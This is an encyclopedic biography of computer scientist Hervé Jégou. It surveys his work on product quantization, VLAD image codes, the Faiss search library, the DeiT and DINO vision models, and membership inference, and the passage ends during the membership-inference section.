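# Hervé Jégou: a research career from vector search to image watermarking

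## Education and Inria: searching compressed vectors, 2002 to 2015

Hervé Jégou is a French computer scientist who works on image search, data compression and computer vision. His best-known methods search billions of compressed vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent images and texts. He also helped develop Faiss, the open-source search library from Facebook AI Research, and has worked on tracing training data and watermarking generated images.

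Jégou studied at the École normale supérieure de Cachan and earned a master's degree (2002) and a doctorate (2005) at the University of Rennes 1. According to his old Inria page, he worked on error-resilient compression and joint source-channel coding during his doctorate. Compression removes redundancy from data, so one wrong bit can garble everything after it. Joint source-channel coding designs the compression and the protection against such errors together. He published on it with Christine Guillemot, and his thesis won a national prize from the Club EEA, a French electrical engineering association, according to IRISA's *Selected Publications*, a list of his papers up to January 2015.

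In 2006, Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, gave Jégou a permanent post in Grenoble, in Cordelia Schmid's computer vision team LEAR. He moved to Inria's Rennes centre in 2009, but most of his co-authors on this work were in Grenoble. The title slide of Matthijs Douze's 2010 talk *Compressed local descriptors for fast image and video search in large databases* lists Jégou in Rennes, Douze and Schmid in Grenoble, and Patrick Pérez at the company Technicolor. The first technical report on product quantization, the method Jégou is best known for, came out in August 2009, the year he moved, so some of that work was presumably done in Grenoble.

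### From compression to search

A program that searches images by content first turns each image, or each distinctive spot in it, into a vector (now often called an embedding). Similar images get nearby vectors, so the program looks for the stored vectors closest to the query's vector, which is called nearest-neighbour search. At the time, the usual vector for a spot was SIFT. It lays a 4 × 4 grid over the area around the spot and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of 8 directions in each cell, which makes 128 numbers. Closeness is measured by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' corresponding numbers.

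People wanted to use such searches to recognise a building from another angle and to catch edited copies of a picture or film. One of Jégou's early projects, RAFFUT (2007 to 2009, with the company Advestigo), indexed video for copyright enforcement.

In one of the team's tests, a million images yielded about two billion SIFT vectors, some 2,000 per image. Each vector has 128 numbers and takes 512 bytes at four bytes per number, so two billion fill about a terabyte. Search trees work well in two or three dimensions, but in 128 they are no faster than checking every vector. The popular approximate methods of the time gained speed by accepting a small chance of missing the true neighbour, but two leading ones, locality-sensitive hashing and the software package FLANN, still needed the original vectors for a final check. Those vectors had to be in main memory for the search to be fast, so memory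 limited how many vectors these methods could handle.

Quantization compresses a vector by replacing it with the closest entry in a fixed list, called the codebook, so that only the entry's number needs to be stored. The k-means algorithm learns the codebook from example vectors. It starts with k entries, assigns each training vector to its nearest entry, moves each entry to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps. The entries are called centroids, and all vectors that share a nearest centroid form a cell.

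Jégou's contribution was, in his words, "to search in a compressed set of vectors without decompressing it", whereas compressed data is ordinarily decoded before use. He and his colleagues developed the idea in stages, which Douze recounts on a project page, INRIA's *Image indexing projects*. Their Hamming Embedding of 2008 sorted SIFT vectors into cells and gave each vector a short string of bits. The program compared two strings by counting the positions where they differ (the Hamming distance). This is fast but coarse, since there are only 65 possible distances between two 64-bit strings. Product quantization grew out of the attempt to extend such methods to vectors in general.

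The influence of his training is clearest in a later paper. *Polysemous codes* (Douze, Jégou and Perronnin, 2016) drew on 1990s algorithms for quantizers that had to work over a noisy channel. Such a quantizer numbers its entries so that a wrong bit tends to produce a similar entry, which limits the damage. In a search index, the same numbering makes the count of differing bits a rough guide to distance, accurate enough to discard most candidates before a finer calculation.

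### Product quantization

In *Product quantization for nearest neighbor search* (2011), Jégou, Douze and Schmid wanted to use 64-bit codes for accuracy. A 64-bit code can refer to any of 2⁶⁴ entries, about 18 billion billion. Nobody can learn a list that long, because k-means needs several training vectors per entry, and no computer could store it.

So they cut each SIFT vector of 128 numbers into 8 pieces of 16 numbers. For each of the 8 positions, k-means learns a separate list of 256 typical pieces. To store a vector, the program replaces each piece with the index of the closest entry in its list. Each index takes one byte, so the whole vector takes eight. The entries can still be combined in 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ ways, but the lists hold only 8 × 256 × 16 = 32,768 numbers, about 131 kilobytes. Storing a billion vectors this way takes 8 gigabytes instead of 512.

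Product quantization was already common in signal compression, as the authors point out. What they believed to be new was its use for nearest-neighbour search, and there the gain comes from the way distances break up. Call the query x and a stored vector y, write xⱼ and yⱼ for their j-th pieces, and qⱼ(yⱼ) for the list entry that stands in for yⱼ. Then

d(x, y)² ≈ ‖x₁ − q₁(y₁)‖² + ‖x₂ − q₂(y₂)‖² + … + ‖x₈ − q₈(y₈)‖²

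For a given query, each term on the right can take only 256 values, one for each entry in that piece's list. The program calculates all 8 × 256 = 2,048 values once and stores them in tables, which takes about as much computation as comparing the query with 256 full vectors. Each stored vector then takes eight look-ups and a sum. If its code begins 17, 203, the program adds entry 17 of the first table to entry 203 of the second, and so on. It never rebuilds the vector, and it can skip the square root because this does not change the ranking.

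The query stays uncompressed. Compressing it would save almost nothing, since there is only one query for what may be a billion stored vectors, and each comparison would still take eight look-ups. It would also add error. When only the stored vector y is compressed, the triangle inequality ensures that the estimated distance is off by at most the distance between y and its compressed approximation. The mean squared error of the estimated distances is therefore at most the quantizer's own mean squared error, which quantizers are designed to minimise. Compressing the query too would double this bound.

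Experiments showed the benefit of leaving the query uncompressed. On SIFT vectors cut into eight pieces, an uncompressed query with 64 entries per list (six bits per piece) did as well as a compressed one with 256 (eight bits). On GIST vectors, which describe a whole image in 960 numbers, leaving the query uncompressed raised accuracy from 0.446 to 0.652 and search time from 16.8 to 17.2 milliseconds.

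The accuracy measure is recall@100, the share of queries for which the true nearest neighbour appears among the first 100 results. With 64-bit codes and a database of a million vectors, it was 0.921 for SIFT and 0.652 for GIST. Spectral hashing, a rival method that also used 64 bits, scored 0.132 on GIST. Recall@100 counts a neighbour ranked ninety-ninth the same as one ranked first, so an application that needs the exact nearest neighbour has to store the original vectors and check the shortlist against them.

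The estimated distances are also too small on average, because a centroid doesn't capture the spread of the vectors around it. Jégou and colleagues derived a correction that adds back the average spread. It removed nearly all the bias but made individual estimates noisier and search results slightly worse, so they recommended it only for people who need the distances themselves.

The method's weakness is that its accuracy depends on how the vector is divided. On GIST, recall@100 was only 0.338 when the numbers were taken in their original order. It reached 0.652 when numbers describing the same edge direction were grouped together, but that requires knowing how the vector was built. Jégou and his coauthors left automatic grouping as an open problem.

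### The inverted file

Comparing a query with one vector takes only eight look-ups, but doing so for two billion vectors is still a lot of computation. The 2011 paper therefore adds an inverted file, a structure familiar from text search that lists the documents containing each word. In place of words, it uses the cells of a coarse quantizer with between a thousand and a million centroids, and each cell has a list of the vectors that fall in it. The search covers only the lists for the few cells nearest the query.

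Within a cell, the program encodes the residual, the difference between the vector and the cell's centroid. Residuals are smaller than the vectors, so the same eight bytes describe them more precisely. Each entry also needs an identifier of 8 to 32 bits, so a billion vectors take up between 9 and 12 gigabytes.

In the GIST tests, the number of cells visited per query affected both speed and accuracy. Scanning all million codes took 17.2 milliseconds. With 1,024 cells and one visit per query, the time fell to 1.5 milliseconds, but recall@100 fell to 0.308 because the true neighbour often lies just across a cell border, where the search misses it. Eight visits took 8.8 milliseconds and gave a recall of 0.682, faster and more accurate than the full scan. With 64 visits, recall rose to 0.744, but the search took 65.9 milliseconds, nearly four times as long as the full scan. This is probably because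 the query's residual differs from cell to cell, so each visit needs a new set of lookup tables, and for vectors of 960 numbers, computing them takes much longer than scanning the codes. Splitting the data into 8,192 cells cut the number of codes compared in 64 visits to a fifth but did not shorten the search.

The test highlighted in the abstract searched two billion SIFT vectors from a million images, using 30,000 query vectors from ten other images. The index had 20,000 cells, and each query visited one. Jégou and his coauthors reported search times of a few milliseconds at most per query vector and found the method about as fast as Hamming Embedding on large sets. They gave no accuracy figure for this test, so it is evidence only that the method was fast and fit in memory. The closest accuracy figure at that size comes from a separate image search among a million unrelated pictures, where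 product quantization scored 0.517 and Hamming Embedding 0.497. This was a modest gain over their own earlier method, and much smaller than the gain over spectral hashing.

Inria later sold licences for the code. The combination of inverted file and product quantization later became a core part of Faiss, and Jégou used the inverted file again in his work at Meta on tracing images.

### VLAD: one short code per image

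An image with 2,000 SIFT vectors takes up 16 kilobytes even when each vector is compressed to eight bytes. Searching hundreds of millions of images required representing each image with a single vector. The standard method was the bag of words, which uses k-means to learn a vocabulary of typical SIFT vectors ("visual words") and counts how often each occurs in the image. Good accuracy required 20,000 to 200,000 visual words and more than 10 kilobytes per image.

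Jégou, Douze, Schmid and Pérez proposed an alternative in *Aggregating local descriptors into a compact image representation* (2010). They called it VLAD, for "vector of locally aggregated descriptors", a descriptor being a vector such as SIFT that describes one spot. It works as follows:

1. K-means learns a very small vocabulary, typically 16 or 64 centroids μ₁, …, μₖ.
2. Each descriptor x in the image goes to its nearest centroid.
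3. For each centroid, the program adds up the differences: vᵢ = Σ (x − μᵢ), over all descriptors x assigned to μᵢ.
4. It joins the sums end to end and scales the result to length 1. With 16 centroids this gives 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers.
5. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, reduces these to about a hundred numbers, and product quantization turns them into a code of, say, 16 bytes.

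VLAD's advantage over the bag of words comes from the third step. If three descriptors fall in a cell, all a little to one side of its centroid, a bag of words records only that there are three, while VLAD records the direction and size of the shift. VLAD can therefore use a few dozen centroids where a bag of words needs thousands of words.

The fifth step took some care. Principal component analysis packs most of the variation into the first few numbers, while product quantization gives every piece the same number of bits, so the important pieces would be encoded too coarsely. A random rotation between the two operations spreads the variation evenly, and it worked as well as a rotation designed for the purpose. The number of dimensions to keep is a compromise, because dropping more of them loses information and keeping more increases the quantization error. Both losses are squared distances,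 so Jégou and his coauthors could add them and choose the number that minimized the total.

Jégou, Perronnin and colleagues compared the results on two public collections in *Aggregating local image descriptors into compact codes* (2012). Holidays has 1,491 holiday photographs, 500 of which serve as queries. Its score, mean average precision, reaches 100 per cent when the relevant images always come first. Kentucky has four pictures of each of 2,550 objects, and its score is the average number of correct pictures among the first four results.

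| Image representation | Bytes per image | Holidays (%) | Kentucky (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, 20,000 words | 10,364 | 43.7 | 2.87 |
| Bag of words, 200,000 words | 12,886 | 54.0 | 2.81 |
| Compressed bag of words (the team's 2009 method) | 20 | 25.5 | 2.07 |
| VLAD, 16 centroids | 16 | 46.0 | 2.88 |
| VLAD, 64 centroids | 40 | 49.5 | 3.10 |
| Fisher vector, 64 components | 16 | 50.6 | 3.10 |
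| Fisher vector, 256 components | 320 | 63.4 | 3.47 |

According to the 2010 abstract, VLAD achieves accuracy comparable to the bag of words in 20 bytes, 16 for the code and four for an identifier. This is true when the bag of words uses the smaller vocabulary. Compared with the larger vocabulary, VLAD at 16 bytes scores eight points lower on Holidays and slightly higher on Kentucky, using roughly an eight-hundredth of the memory. The abstract also gives a search time of about 50 milliseconds for 10 million images.

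The Fisher vector, in the last two rows, is older and more general than VLAD, and Florent Perronnin had brought it to image search. It lets each descriptor belong partly to several clusters and takes the spread of each cluster into account. VLAD is the limiting case in which all clusters have equal weight and their spread shrinks to zero. It is simpler, but was usually somewhat less accurate in the 2012 comparison. The largest test in that paper, which searched 100 million images in 245 milliseconds on one processor core, used Fisher vectors at 68 bytes per image, not VLAD or the 20-byte code.

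### What compression costs, and later repairs

Results on small collections overstate how well these methods work on large ones. When Jégou and colleagues mixed the Holidays pictures with a million others, the 20-byte Fisher code scored 27.9 per cent and the earlier VLAD system 24.1. They saw such codes as a way to make a shortlist, which a slower geometric comparison would then check.

Shortening VLAD vectors lowers search accuracy more than quantizing them afterwards does. *From images to descriptors and back again* (Pérez, 2014) gives figures for a collection of Oxford buildings mixed with about 100,000 other photographs. The best VLAD with 8,192 numbers scored 45.6 per cent. Cutting it to 128 numbers lowered the score to 26.6, and compressing those into 16 bytes with product quantization lowered it to 22.2. Quantization therefore accounts for 4.4 of the 23.4 points lost.

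When searching for copies of an image, the accuracy lost by shortening the vectors depends on how the copy was altered. In the 2012 tests, VLAD with 64 centroids scored 97.7 per cent on images cropped to half their area, and 94.2 per cent after its vectors were reduced to 128 numbers. On severe changes, such as printing and rescanning, heavy blur or partial covering, the same reduction lowered its score from 59.2 to 42.7 per cent. A bag-of-words representation with 200,000 visual words scored 70.7 per cent on the severely changed images.

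The same circle of researchers made several improvements to VLAD. The 2012 paper recommends replacing each number in the vector with its square root, keeping the sign, so that a repeated pattern such as a brick wall does not dominate. *Revisiting the VLAD image representation* (2013), by Jonathan Delhumeau, Philippe-Henri Gosselin, Jégou and Pérez, also scales every difference to the same length before summing and gives each cell its own coordinate axes. In Pérez's figures for Holidays, a series of such changes raised an uncompressed VLAD from 51.8 to 65.8 per cent, and taking SIFT vectors densely across the whole image raised it to 76.6. These changes improve the starting vector but do not reduce the loss from shortening it.

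*NetVLAD* (Arandjelović, Gronat and colleagues, 2016) turned VLAD into a neural network layer. Instead of assigning each descriptor to a single centroid, it used soft assignments, so that training could adjust the centroids and descriptors together for place recognition.

Others worked on product quantization itself. *Locally Optimized Product Quantization for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Kalantidis and Avrithis, 2014) learns a separate rotation and division into pieces for each cell of the inverted file. It set new accuracy records on several public collections, one of them with a billion vectors, and the extra time and memory it needs do not grow with the size of the data. *Composite Quantization for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2014) does not divide vectors into pieces. It approximates each vector by the sum of several full-length entries, one from each list. Distances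 to such a sum cannot normally be computed by adding up look-ups, because the entries interact. The method therefore trains the lists so that the interaction is the same constant for every code, which leaves the ranking unchanged. By the time Jégou co-wrote *A Survey of Product Quantization* with Matsui, Uchida and colleagues, there were many such variants.

### The last Inria years

In 2011, Jégou, Philippe Weinzaepfel and Pérez showed that one can rebuild a recognisable picture from its SIFT vectors alone, by finding patches with similar vectors in other images and pasting them together. Pérez later raised the concern that an image index might leak private content.

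His largest individual grant was VIAMASS, a starting grant worth 1.5 million euros from the European Research Council's 2013 call. According to CORDIS, the EU's research results service, the project aimed to find links between all the images in a huge collection without waiting for a query. Comparing every image with every other is impractical, since a million images make some 500 billion pairs. One approach in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* is group testing, which compares the query with a single vector representing a whole group of images and so can rule out many at once.

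CORDIS's *Ploughing through digital image collections* describes VIAMASS as a five-year effort. Jégou's own page says it ran from 2014 to 2015, which fits better with his move to Facebook AI Research in 2015. Douze took leave from Inria to join the same laboratory that November.

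## Facebook AI Research: the Faiss library and vision transformers, 2015 to 2023

Facebook (2015) announced on 2 June that it was adding a Paris team to its AI research laboratory, FAIR, which already had teams in Menlo Park and New York. Jégou joined when the Paris laboratory opened and was a manager and then director, according to a press release from Kyutai (2023), the laboratory he moved to next. The Paris laboratory's first head was Florent Perronnin, who had brought the Fisher vector to image search and came to Facebook from Xerox, as the French magazine *Technologie* (2016) reported. Douze continued to work on large-scale indexing at the new laboratory.

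The Paris laboratory also co-supervised doctoral students, and Asterès' *The effects of Meta FAIR on human capital* (2025) counts 42 who had finished their theses. Jégou also took on interns, including Baldassarre, who started in June 2022. His internship led to a paper on compressing images with neural networks, a subject close to that of Jégou's own doctorate.

### Searching on graphics processors

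Facebook released Faiss in 2017, along with the paper *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (Johnson, Douze and Jégou, 2017). Jeff Johnson worked in New York, and Douze and Jégou worked in Paris.

A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits it to computing distances. But a search must also pick the k smallest distances from a long list. This step, called k-selection, was slow in earlier GPU programs. On an ordinary processor, a program keeps the best k values so far in a structure called a heap and updates it one value at a time. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, which work best when all 32 threads run the same instruction. Heap updates take a different path for each value, so most of the threads in a warp would sit idle.

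The team's algorithm, WarpSelect, gives each query's list of distances to one warp. Each thread keeps a sorted queue of two to eight candidates, depending on k, and the warp shares a longer queue of the k smallest values. A thread discards any new value larger than everything in its queue. Otherwise it inserts the value and drops its largest one. When the largest value in any thread's queue is smaller than the k-th best in the shared queue, the warp merges and re-sorts all the queues. Merges happen less often as the scan goes on, because fewer new values are small enough to enter the threads' queues. The queues stay in the GPU's registers, which can move data about 250 times faster than its main memory, and the program reads the list only once.

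No method can select faster than the GPU can read the list. WarpSelect reached up to 55 per cent of that limit. On lists of 128,000 values, it was 1.6 times as fast as an earlier GPU library at picking the smallest 100 and twice as fast at picking the smallest 1,000.

The abstract's larger figure, 8.5 times faster than the previous best GPU system, is for a complete search through a billion SIFT vectors on one GPU. With eight bytes per vector, the true nearest neighbour was among the first ten results for 37.6 per cent of queries, at 17.7 microseconds per query. The earlier system reached 35 per cent at 150 microseconds. These times are averages over a batch of 10,000 queries, so they don't measure how long a single query would take on its own.

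The paper also dealt with a weakness of the inverted file, the need to build new lookup tables for every cell a search visits. Johnson and colleagues avoided most of this work with a rearrangement that Artem Babenko and Victor Lempitsky had published in 2014. Write x for the query, c for the centroid of a cell and r for the compressed residual of a stored vector. Then

‖x − c − r‖² = (‖r‖² + 2⟨c, r⟩) + ‖x − c‖² − 2⟨x, r⟩

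where ⟨c, r⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. The part in brackets does not involve the query, so the program can calculate it in advance. It already knows ‖x − c‖² from choosing the cells. The last term does not involve the cell, so one set of tables per query is enough. For a query of 960 numbers, eight-byte codes and 64 visits, this replaces about 15.7 million multiplications with 250,000, plus some 130,000 additions. The catch is that the precomputed part takes up memory for every cell, so the team used it on GPUs only when there was room.

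The main demonstration was a neighbour graph, which links every vector in a collection to its ten nearest neighbours. Jégou's VIAMASS project at Inria had aimed to find such links across a whole collection. Johnson and colleagues built their graphs by running every vector as a query against a compressed index. On four GPUs, building a graph of 95 million photographs took 35 minutes, and over 80 per cent of the neighbours were correct. A graph of a billion vectors took about six hours at lower quality and just under twelve at higher quality, including the time to build the index. The largest earlier neighbour graph they knew of covered 36.5 million vectors and had taken 128 servers four and a half days.

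### Faiss as a toolbox

At Inria, the first product quantization code relied on Yael, a library with fast clustering routines and an interface to Matlab and Python. Faiss follows some of the same principles but covers far more methods, as Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Faiss library*. Douze is the first of the paper's nine authors and Jégou is the last. A journal version appeared in 2026, according to the publication list *Hervé Jégou*.

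Users build a Faiss index from parts that can shorten or rotate the vectors, sort them into cells, compress them, and recheck a shortlist against more accurate copies. Faiss does not produce the vectors, and it is not a database, since it lacks features such as transactions and simultaneous writes to an index by several programs.

Each of these choices involves a trade-off between speed, memory and accuracy. For a fixed amount of memory, a setting is worth using if no other setting is both faster and more accurate. One test had three adjustable parameters, with 5,808 possible combinations. Raising any of the three makes a search slower and more accurate, so each result limits how fast and accurate the untested combinations can be. This let Faiss skip most of the combinations. It ran 398 and found 87 worth using.

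With an inverted file, much depends on the number of cells. If N vectors fall evenly into K cells and a search visits P of them, it computes

K + P × N/K

distances: K to find the nearest cells, and the rest inside them. This is smallest when K = √(PN), or about 32,000 cells for a billion vectors and one visit. In practice, tests on SIFT vectors favoured 15 to 20 times √N, partly because Faiss can find the nearest cells without checking all of them. With the number of cells tuned to the collection, ten times as many vectors took only about 2.2 times as long to search when the target was to find the true nearest neighbour for 90 per cent of queries, and 2.8 times as long when it was 99 per cent.

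Faiss also includes graph indexes, the main alternative to the inverted file. A graph index links each stored vector to a few dozen others, and a search follows the links towards the query. HNSW, one such index, is now the most popular choice for medium-sized collections. But 64 links at four bytes each take 256 bytes per vector, while a short product quantization code takes eight. Douze and colleagues recommend graphs when memory is not a constraint, typically below a million vectors. Above ten million, the time to build the graph usually becomes the obstacle. When the vectors must be compressed to fit in memory, they consider inverted files the only option.

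The library now includes additive quantizers, which represent a vector as a sum of full-length entries and are somewhat more accurate than product quantization for the same number of bytes. They take longer to encode vectors, so product quantization remains widely used.

The October 2025 version of the paper reports that Faiss has 37,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and 6 million downloads, and that the GPU paper has more than 5,200 citations. Stars and downloads measure use only loosely, and commercial adoption is better evidence. The vector database company Zilliz relies on Faiss as a core engine, and its competitor Pinecone started with Faiss before rewriting its engine in another programming language.

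The largest index in the paper holds 1.5 trillion vectors and takes about a second per query. It has an inverted file with ten million cells but does not use product quantization. Because the search had to be accurate, its builders stored 72 six-bit numbers per vector, or 54 bytes. Content moderation is another major use of Faiss. People label images and videos that break a platform's rules, and a program stores the embeddings of this material in Faiss. It then searches for close matches to new posts, and another classifier or a human reviewer checks the matches.

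### DeiT: a vision transformer without a private dataset

From about 2019, many embeddings came from neural networks that Jégou's colleagues were training, and he worked on those networks too. The standard design for image recognition was the convolutional network, or convnet, which slides small filters across a picture. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

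In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which has much less of this built in. It cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 and turns each patch into a vector. In every layer, the network calculates three new vectors from each patch vector, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each patch's query with the keys of all the patches, and the better the match, the more of that patch's value goes into the update. In matrix form,

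Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An extra vector, the class token, goes through the layers with the patches and gathers information from them. The final classifier uses only this token.

Transformers seemed to need far more training examples than convnets, because they must learn from examples what convnets have built in. Dosovitskiy's team pre-trained its best models on JFT-300M, a private collection of 300 million labelled images, and concluded that transformers generalise poorly without enough data. The team's base model, when trained only on ImageNet, a public collection with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, classified 77.9 per cent of the test images correctly. The best convnets scored around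 84 or 85 per cent.

*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, by Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), showed that much of the gap came from the training method. Hugo Touvron, who was at both Facebook and Sorbonne University, was the first author. Jégou was last of six, a place that usually goes to a senior researcher in this field. The paper's main model, DeiT, has the same architecture as Dosovitskiy's base model, with the same 86 million parameters. Training it on ImageNet took 53 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, and it scored 81.8 per cent.

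Most of the recipe consists of ways to get more out of each image:

- RandAugment distorts pictures at random, and random erasing blanks out part of them.
- Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, while CutMix pastes a piece of one picture into another.
- Repeated augmentation puts several altered versions of the same picture into one batch.
- Stochastic depth skips layers at random during training.

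The team also cut weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, from 0.3 to 0.05. Almost none of these changes were new, and Ross Wightman's software library timm, on which the team built, had already raised the base model's accuracy from 77.9 to 79.35 per cent. The team added a working combination and tests of its parts. Without Mixup and CutMix, accuracy fell from 81.8 to 75.8 per cent, and without repeated augmentation it fell to 76.5. Without random erasing or stochastic depth, the network barely learned anything, though that may be because the team left the other settings unchanged.

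The new element was a form of distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from the output of another (the teacher). The teacher was a convnet that scored 82.9 per cent and had also trained only on ImageNet. A teacher can correct labels that the distortions have made wrong. For example, if a random crop cuts the cat out of a picture labelled "cat", the teacher's output is still based on what remains in the crop.

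Touvron and colleagues gave the student a second extra vector, the distillation token. It goes through the layers like the class token, but its output is trained to match the teacher's top prediction instead of the true label. Each token has its own classifier, and the model adds the two classifiers' probabilities to make its final prediction.

| Base-size transformer | Accuracy at 224 pixels (%) | Accuracy at 384 pixels (%) |
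|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy's version, ImageNet only | – | 77.9 |
| DeiT, no distillation | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| DeiT, learning the teacher's full probabilities | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| DeiT, learning the teacher's top guess, no extra token | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| DeiT with distillation token | 83.4 | 84.5 |
| DeiT with distillation token, longer training | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| Dosovitskiy's version, pre-trained on JFT-300M | – | 84.15 |

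Most of the gain from distillation came from using the teacher's top prediction. The token itself added only 0.4 to 0.5 points, but it did have a distinct effect. When the team used two ordinary class tokens instead, the two became nearly identical during training and accuracy did not improve.

The kind of teacher mattered more than its accuracy. A transformer teacher with 81.8 per cent accuracy produced a student with 81.9, while a convnet teacher with 81.7 produced one with 82.7. Touvron and colleagues thought the student was probably picking up some of the convnet's built-in assumptions. If so, the version of DeiT trained without distillation is better evidence than the distilled one that transformers can do without those assumptions. It beat Dosovitskiy's ImageNet-only result by more than five points.

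DeiT mattered because it allowed a group with one good machine and a public dataset to train a competitive vision transformer. Other models had already scored higher. A much larger transformer pre-trained on JFT-300M had reached 88.55 per cent, and one convnet trained only on ImageNet had reached 85.8 per cent, though it processed images at less than a third of DeiT's speed.

### DINO: learning without labels

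Four months later, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presented DINO, a self-supervised learning method that uses no labels. Mathilde Caron, who was at both Facebook and Inria, led the paper. Jégou is fourth of the seven authors, and Armand Joulin is last.

DINO also has a student and a teacher, but nobody trains the teacher beforehand. The two networks have the same architecture, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. After each step,

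θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ

where θₜ and θₛ are the parameters of the teacher and the student, and λ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training. From each picture, the program takes two large crops and several small ones. The teacher processes only the large crops and the student processes all of them. For each crop, a network outputs a list of scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities for one crop match the teacher's for a different crop of the same picture. To do this from a small crop showing an ear, say, the student has to pick up what ears have to do with the rest of the animal.

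The averaging is essential. Accuracy was 72.8 per cent with the running average as the teacher, but only 0.1 per cent with an exact copy of the student, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. The averaged teacher was more accurate than the student throughout training, so it gave the student a better target.

The two networks can match perfectly without learning anything if they give the same output for every picture. In this failure, called collapse, either one score dominates for every picture or all the scores are equal. DINO prevents collapse with two operations on the teacher's output.

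Centring subtracts a running average of the teacher's past scores, so that no single score can dominate for every image. On its own, this pushes the output towards equal scores. Sharpening counters that by dividing the scores by a small number, the temperature, before the softmax, which exaggerates their differences. If two scores differ by 0.1, the student's temperature of 0.1 makes the larger one 2.7 times as probable as the smaller, and the teacher's starting temperature of 0.04 makes it about 12 times as probable. Training collapsed when Caron and colleagues removed either operation, and worked when they used both.

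To test the resulting vectors, they left the network unchanged and classified ImageNet pictures in two ways. The first used a linear classifier trained on the vectors with labels, and reached 80.1 per cent accuracy with a base-size transformer and patches of 8 × 8 pixels. The second used a nearest-neighbour search, classifying each picture by a vote among the labels of the 20 closest training images. This reached 78.3 per cent with a small transformer, close to the 79.8 per cent of a small transformer trained with labels, though the latter used larger patches.

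Nearest-neighbour accuracy matters for image search because it measures whether similar pictures get nearby vectors. It differed greatly between architectures. With DINO training, a standard convnet scored 75.3 per cent with the linear classifier but only 67.5 with nearest neighbours. A small transformer of about the same size and speed scored 77.0 with the classifier and 74.5 with nearest neighbours.

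DINO vectors were also good at finding altered copies of pictures. On an Inria collection of pictures changed by blurring, insertions or printing and scanning, they scored 85.5 per cent, against 82.5 for MultiGrain, an image retrieval network that Jégou had helped design. The DINO networks' attention maps also traced the outlines of objects, although nobody had marked any objects in training. Their overlap with the true outlines was 45.9 per cent, against 27.3 for the same transformer trained with labels.

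### DINOv2 and later results

Two years later, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) used vector search to build the training data for DINO's successor, *DINOv2*. They started with 1.2 billion images from the web and removed near-duplicates. They then used pictures from curated collections such as ImageNet as queries, typically keeping the four nearest web images for each. For small collections, they sampled from clusters of similar images. They searched with Faiss, using inverted files and product quantization, and the whole process took less than two days on 160 GPUs. It produced a set of 142 million images. Training on this set rather than on the same number of unselected web images raised accuracy on a collection of plant and animal species from 68.0 to 82.3 per cent, but slightly lowered the score for outlining objects. Jégou is 22nd of the 26 authors and not among those marked as the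 core team, so his direct part was probably small.

DINOv2 beat DINO on both ImageNet tests, scoring 83.5 per cent with nearest neighbours and 86.5 per cent with the linear classifier. It also beat DeiT's best score, though with a model of 1.1 billion parameters and far more training images. Further training with labels raised its score to 88.9 per cent, compared with the ImageNet record of 91.1 per cent at the time. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, reports that DINOv2 beat OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned images, on most benchmarks. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has since released DINOv3.

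## Tracing data and watermarking images at Meta, 2018 to 2023

A trained network responds slightly differently to its training images than to images it has never processed. From 2018, Jégou and colleagues studied how to detect that difference. They then began altering images before release to make the images' later use easier to trace. Alexandre Sablayrolles, who was at both Facebook and Inria, led the papers on training data, with Jégou as last author. Pierre Fernandez, at both Meta and Inria's Rennes centre, led three papers on marking images, written with Jégou, Douze, the Rennes watermarking researcher Teddy Furon and others.

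### Detecting training images

Membership inference means working out whether a given image was in a network's training set. In *Déjà Vu*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018) gave privacy and intellectual property as reasons to study it, and they also wanted to catch inflated test scores. Researchers often compare classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public, so a competitor could secretly train on some of them and report a better result.

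A network's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any category, tends to be higher for images it was trained on. Their check compares the distribution of confidence on the validation images with the distribution on test images whose labels are secret. When the team added 10,000 validation images to the training set, the two distributions differed by an amount that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. With 5,000, the difference was too small for a firm conclusion.

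Identifying whether a single image had been used in training was harder. The team tested equal numbers of training and other images, so guessing would be right half the time. They counted an image as training data if the network's loss on it fell below a threshold. The loss is an error score that is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. For a large convnet trained on unaltered images, this rule was right 90.4 per cent of the time. When training included random mirroring and cropping, this fell to 68.0 per cent. Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that such alterations protect privacy effectively.

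Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, worked out the best possible test in theory. They assumed that training produces parameters θ with a probability proportional to e^(−L(θ)/T), where L(θ) is the total loss on the training images and T reflects how random the training is. For an image z, Bayes' rule then leads to the score

s = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T

where ℓ(θ, z) is the network's loss on z, and τ(z) is the typical loss on z of networks that never trained on it. The higher the score, the more likely it is that z was in the training set. Subtracting from τ(z) corrects for easy images, on which any network has a low loss. The parameters matter only through the loss, so under these assumptions someone who can inspect them has no advantage over someone who knows only the loss.

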